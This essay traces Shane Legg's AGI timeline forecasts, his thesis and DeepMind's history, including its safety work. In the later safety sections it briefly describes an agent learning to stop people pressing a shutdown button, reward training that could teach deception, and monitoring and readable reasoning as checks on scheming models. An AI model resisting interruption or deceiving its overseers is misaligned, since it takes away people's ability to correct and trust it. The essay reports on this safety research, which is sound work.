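Legg assumed in both of his 2011 forecasts that no catastrophe would intervene, but the forecasts describe quite different beliefs. A log-normal curve rises from zero to a peak and then falls slowly, and its mode and mean determine it completely. Counting from the end of 2011, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean was 16. The natural logarithm of mean/mode for a log-normal curve equals 1.5σ², where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.37. The median is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), or about 14.9 years, which falls near the start of 2027.

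This curve gives only about a 2% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2018, and more than 99% by 2050. In the interview, Legg had put these at 10% and 90%. A log-normal curve fitted to the interview figures has its mode in the early 2020s and its mean in the early 2030s. He was probably giving round numbers both times, so neither tail deserves much weight. Still, the interview figures allow for a much longer wait than the blog posts do, which partly answers Shulman's objection.

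In 2009, Legg's forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, with the even-odds date somewhat earlier, and he was not yet using the term "minimal AGI". Frontier Voices' profile *shane legg* misstates this forecast when it credits him with sixteen years of consistency, saying that in 2009 he first gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028.

### The same odds with less time left

In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He repeated the figure on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, this time for minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he posted that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

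Repeating the same odds for the same date changes the forecast if time has passed and human-level AI has not arrived. In October 2023, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. This roughly matched the log-normal curve of December 2011, which, given that human-level AI had not yet arrived, implied a 42% chance before the start of 2028 and 51% before the end of that year. By December 2025, the same curve implied 26% and 36% respectively, so in repeating 50% Legg had become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

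By late November 2026 the curve gave about a 15% chance of arrival before 2028, and the wider curve from the interview gave about 7%. Legg's 65% is more than four times the higher figure. The 2011 forecast therefore lends little support to his 2026 forecast, which has to rest on what he has seen since.

Part of the difference could come from a change in what Legg is forecasting. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now describes a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

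Legg's earlier forecasts were for "human level" AI, a term he called rather vague in 2011 because any machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If he meant something like minimal AGI, his date has held steady. If he meant full AGI, it has moved to the early 2030s, later than 2028 but within the range he gave in 2009. Minimal AGI seems the more natural reading, because he wrote of "roughly" human-level AI and did not mention exceptional achievement.

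Legg also predicted in 2009 that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In September 2026 he was among those who denied that it had arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is close to his full AGI, so his remark alone does not show whether he thought minimal AGI had arrived, but his forecast in November treated minimal AGI as still to come.

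### Predictions that have come due

One of Legg's smaller predictions was that the fastest computer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, the benchmark Legg used for his graph. The first machine on the list to exceed that speed was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2022. At the end of 2020 the leader was Japan's Fugaku, with 0.44 × 10¹⁸. Legg's date was about two years early, a small error for a ten-year forecast of exponential growth. Fugaku had passed 10¹⁸ in June 2020 on a different benchmark, which allows the less precise arithmetic that AI programs commonly use.

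In December 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, sound processing, language and movement control, all essentially learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but no one had combined them in one system.

The system usually proposed as fulfilling Legg's prediction is Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022. This single network could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some readers of the forecast think Gato confirmed it a little late. One suggested that a determined team could have built something similar in 2019, and that nobody had tried very hard. That may be true, but Legg predicted that such a system would exist, not just that it would be feasible.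 Gato also did not process sound, and it generally needed further training on examples before it could do a new task. Legg's prediction was wrong about the date, but systems of the kind he described appeared within a few years.

The 2011 interviewer asked Legg for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg answered that researchers would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. By 2015, DeepMind's agents had done the first part, learning dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, but the researchers trained a new network for each game.

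Evidence of transfer is much more recent. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The environments are simple grids rather than a rich stream of sights and sounds, so these results meet the milestone only roughly. If they do count, five years from 2026 is 2031, and Legg's milestone gives no particular support to a date before 2028.

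Research on AI predictions gives a general reason to distrust forecasts like Legg's, too. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier ones that had failed. One explanation is that a date two decades away is close enough to excite people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

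Legg's 2009 forecast fits the pattern of placing human-level AI about twenty years away, with a mode 16 years away and a mean 19 years away. But Legg did not keep moving the date, as someone who always thinks human-level AI is twenty years off has to. He chose 2025 when it was about 25 years away and kept it as his most likely year at least until the end of 2011. He then stood by 2028 until it was two years away. He therefore risked being proved wrong, which most such forecasters avoid, though this doesn't show that he had good reasons for the date.

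### The chance of minimal AGI before 2028

The best evidence for Legg's 65% is the recent pace of progress. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model succeeds at it half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's original plot showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the horizon doubled every four months from March 2025 until the end of 2027, it would reach about 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

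However, these are mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check, and success half the time is a low standard for an ordinary job. Developers can train models by trial and reward where a computer can verify the result, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. METR also tried tasks that call for more judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reports, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

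These failures are weaker evidence against minimal AGI than they may seem. Most people could not design a useful evaluation of an AI system either, so the first result bears mainly on full AGI. Models' difficulty with messy everyday work is more relevant to minimal AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Many people with no special talent can do such work, but the models struggled with it. According to the same source, one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI is how far progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones.

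Those who expect a longer wait often argue that present methods cannot close such gaps, however much computing power they get. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey came before most of the rise in time horizons, and experts have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that experts had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in predicting world events, had expected even less. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18.

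Legg is in that last group, and so is his co-founder Demis Hassabis, who expected AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Some outside forecasters expect faster progress than either of them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

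An automated AI researcher and minimal AGI are different targets, and either could come first. A system might do excellent research while failing at tasks any shop assistant can handle, though it might help its makers fix those failures quickly.

To pass Legg's own test for minimal AGI, a system must first succeed at a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings then spend months looking for an ordinary task at which it fails, and they must find none. The trends make it plausible that by the end of 2027 AI will do most of what most people can do. But a 65% chance of passing this test in thirteen months looks high, because the test allows no exceptions and current models are very uneven.

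## From the thesis to DeepMind

Two years after defending his thesis, Legg co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build the kind of machine the thesis warns about in its last chapter. When he completed his doctorate, he had won a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation and a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the counterpart of the non-profit that the thesis recommends. After a postdoc in finance at Lugano, he joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL). Its director was Peter Dayan, whose idea for easing the reference-machine problem appears in the thesis.

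On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a free public talk called "Machine super intelligence" at Birkbeck College, near UCL, for the UK Transhumanist Association. In it he predicted that brain-like systems would arrive before any practical theory of friendly AI. The programme followed the thesis from the definition of intelligence through AIXI to the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" It also covered whether AI designers could learn anything useful from the brain.

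Legg met Demis Hassabis at UCL that year. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took up neuroscience, and his doctoral research was on memory and imagination. Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's since his school days.

### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's first large investor was Peter Thiel, and the connection ran through the Singularity Institute, whose conference, the Singularity Summit, Thiel funded. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, 2019) that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010, three months before DeepMind's official founding on 15 November, and his opening slide showed the company's logo.

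Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, described the meeting to an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis caught Thiel's interest with a remark about the balance between bishop and knight in chess, which Thiel also played, and made his real pitch at Thiel's house the next day.

Legg seems to have brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, the blogger millicosm's summary of Mallaby's history. Two years before the Summit, Yudkowsky had defended putting safety first against Legg's objections.

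The warning in the thesis probably did not attract Thiel's money. Hodson reports that at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence, would take too long to come. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Mallaby writes that he paid $2 million for half the company, roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Legg (2014) confirms in *From academia to industry* that Elon Musk also invested.

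### Atari, neuroscience and AIXI

In the same 2014 summary, Legg describes the founders' vision as combining machine learning with systems neuroscience to create "artificial agents with general intelligence". His thesis was about general agents. The neuroscience came at least as much from Hassabis as from Legg. Hassabis had argued at the Summit for a middle course between writing down rules for intelligence and copying the brain's wiring. He wanted to use the brain's methods of processing information without copying its physical details.

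The clearest case of influence from the thesis is DeepMind's work on Atari games, published in *Nature* as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Legg was a co-author, as was Joel Veness, with whom he had built the practical test of universal intelligence. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 article on defining intelligence when it describes its goal of creating a single algorithm that can handle a wide range of tasks. As in the thesis, an agent receives observations and rewards, here the pixels on the screen and the change in score. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games.

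The Atari agent worked very differently from AIXI, because it had no model of the game and did not look ahead. Its network estimated how much future reward each joystick action would bring, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. It improved these estimates by temporal-difference learning, the method whose apparent use in the brain had encouraged Legg in 2009.

The agent also stored past moments of play and learned from random samples of them. AI researchers had used this technique, called replay, since the early 1990s because it makes better use of limited experience. Hassabis had told the Summit that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. That idea gave DeepMind a reason to take an existing technique seriously, which is a smaller contribution than providing the design.

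The Atari results also fell well short of the thesis's ideal. In the game Breakout, one program learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks, where it could bounce and destroy many of them at once. Hodson points out that the program would have failed if someone had moved the paddle even slightly higher. That would have mattered to Legg in 2008, because his measure is based on success across many environments. Hodson also points out that games provide a score, which the real world seldom does. This criticism applies to Legg's measure too, because every environment in it has a built-in reward.

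Language models are closer to the thesis's ideas than the Atari agents are, but there is less evidence that the thesis influenced them. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the October 2023 interview with Patel, Legg called recent progress "very aligned with what I wrote about in my thesis". He argued that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, are extremely good sequence predictors. In his view, this means much of the work of building something like AIXI is done, and developers can extend the models into powerful agents. Patel pointed out that the thesis discussed testing intelligence by having a machine fill in missing words, which is close to how developers train language models.

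DeepMind did not bet early on predicting text, as it might have if the thesis had guided its strategy on this point. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with scale, and fell behind for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues had disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. The thesis gave a theoretical reason why a good predictor is so valuable, but OpenAI acted on the idea first, and nothing suggests that it got the idea from Legg.

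Legg has moved away from a fully universal measure. He told Patel that the choice of reference machine remains unresolved, and that human intelligence in a human-like environment is the most natural point of comparison. His later definitions of AGI, which refer to what people can do, follow from that change.

### Safety inside the company

When DeepMind began, it was concerned about safety but had little capacity to work on it. Legg told Patel that the company had always had an AGI safety group, but also that it made its first safety hire in about 2013. That person agreed to work on safety only part-time, because he feared that dropping other research would damage his career. So for its first two or three years, the group can hardly have been more than the founders' own interest in the subject.

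The strongest formal commitment came with the sale to Google in January 2014, for about $600 million. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, which would include Legg. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to get Google to agree to such a board.

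There is little evidence that the board had any effect. Five years after the purchase, its membership was still secret. Its power concerned a technology that nobody had yet built, so Google could take over everything else without breaking the agreement. In November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

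In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote that everyone should be thinking very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. Two years later, NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* described him as the leader of DeepMind's safety work, including its "big red button" for stopping a misbehaving machine. An agent that loses reward whenever someone presses such a button may learn to stop people from pressing it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, showed that Q-learning avoids this problem, and that even ideal, uncomputable agents can be made to avoid it. AIXI thus served at DeepMind as a theoretical model for studying safety.

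Legg also co-authored *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, among them Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It addressed the problem Hodson describes, that tasks outside games lack a score. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

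By 2023 Legg thought that rewarding good behaviour was not enough. When Patel asked whether it might train a system to deceive, Legg said that it has "some dangerous aspects". He also expected attempts to contain or limit a very capable system to fail. He proposed instead a system that reasons through the consequences of each option, judges them by ethical principles that society has chosen, and lets people inspect the reasoning. Patel objected several times that a system can understand an ethical code without following it. Legg answered that people should specify the principles and keep checking the system. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the reasoning people see is the reasoning that produces the decision.

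In May of that year, Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His private ranking in 2011 had been similar, but now Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement too.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which also lists Legg as an author, is much more specific than the thesis about what could go wrong. It distinguishes deliberate misuse, misaligned systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes, honest mistakes, and harms from interactions among many parties, and it concentrates on the first two. It proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, using AI to help people judge its work. They then monitor the model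 and restrict its access, in case the training has failed. This second defence gives more weight to limiting a system than Legg had in his conversation with Patel.

### Building the thing one fears

Legg had co-founded DeepMind seven months before he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk in June 2011. In earlier writing, he had explained his reasons for building AI. He thought that abstract analysis of an unknown design would be unreliable, and that someone careless might otherwise build it first.

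The record gives some support to the first reason, because the work on human preferences needed agents that could already learn, and nobody could have run those experiments in 2008. But the example also supports the other side. OpenAI used the same technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and in Mallaby's account, the incentives for a gradual release of AI collapsed once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Hassabis told Mallaby soon afterwards, "this is war." Legg conceded to Patel that the reasoning and world knowledge he wants in an ethical system are partly matters of capability, so safety research of this kind can speed up development of the systems it is meant to make safe.

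The second reason holds only if the careful builder stays ahead, or at least doesn't draw in rivals. Legg recognized this danger in the 2011 interview. He said that greater awareness of AI risk could be "a double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers worried, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race, but he did not mention that a company like his own might start one.

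DeepMind helped do that largely through the people it approached for money and advice. Mallaby says that Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. When Musk described Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth, Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the computing power. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at SpaceX. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby says they listened to the company's plans and then used them to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI.

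OpenAI's founders cited DeepMind and its owner, Google, as a motive in emails that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They were applying to Legg's company much the same reasoning he had used in 2008.

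When Patel asked him about this, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he doubted the difference was large. Other groups had produced the image-recognition results that drew investors to the field, and good ideas often occur to several researchers at once. He also thought DeepMind had given AGI safety some credibility when even the term AGI was on the fringe.

He is probably right that others would have built powerful AI without DeepMind. But if DeepMind barely changed when it arrives, then starting early also gained little time for safety, and only DeepMind's influence on other developers could justify founding it. The evidence on that influence is mixed, because DeepMind made safety research a respectable career but also gave the founders of its main rival a reason to start it. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced,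 citing nuclear non-proliferation treaties as evidence that even hostile states can cooperate.

Legg has since become more open to slowing down. In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika as directors and Legg as managing editor. Its launch essay, as Constantin reports, lists loss of control over self-improving systems as a concern. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, one of the first essays the institute listed, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Legg's 2023 proposal depends on such readable reasoning. The first essays also raise the idea of independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un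 institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026).

Legg told the *Financial Times* that month that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them, and Legg described this as "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". He added that how it would work in practice needed more study, and that no country could handle AI safety alone, according to TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*. These remarks are far from a commitment, and the institute states that its essays are not Google's official view. Legg can publish the case for a slowdown, but Google and its competitors would have to carry it out.
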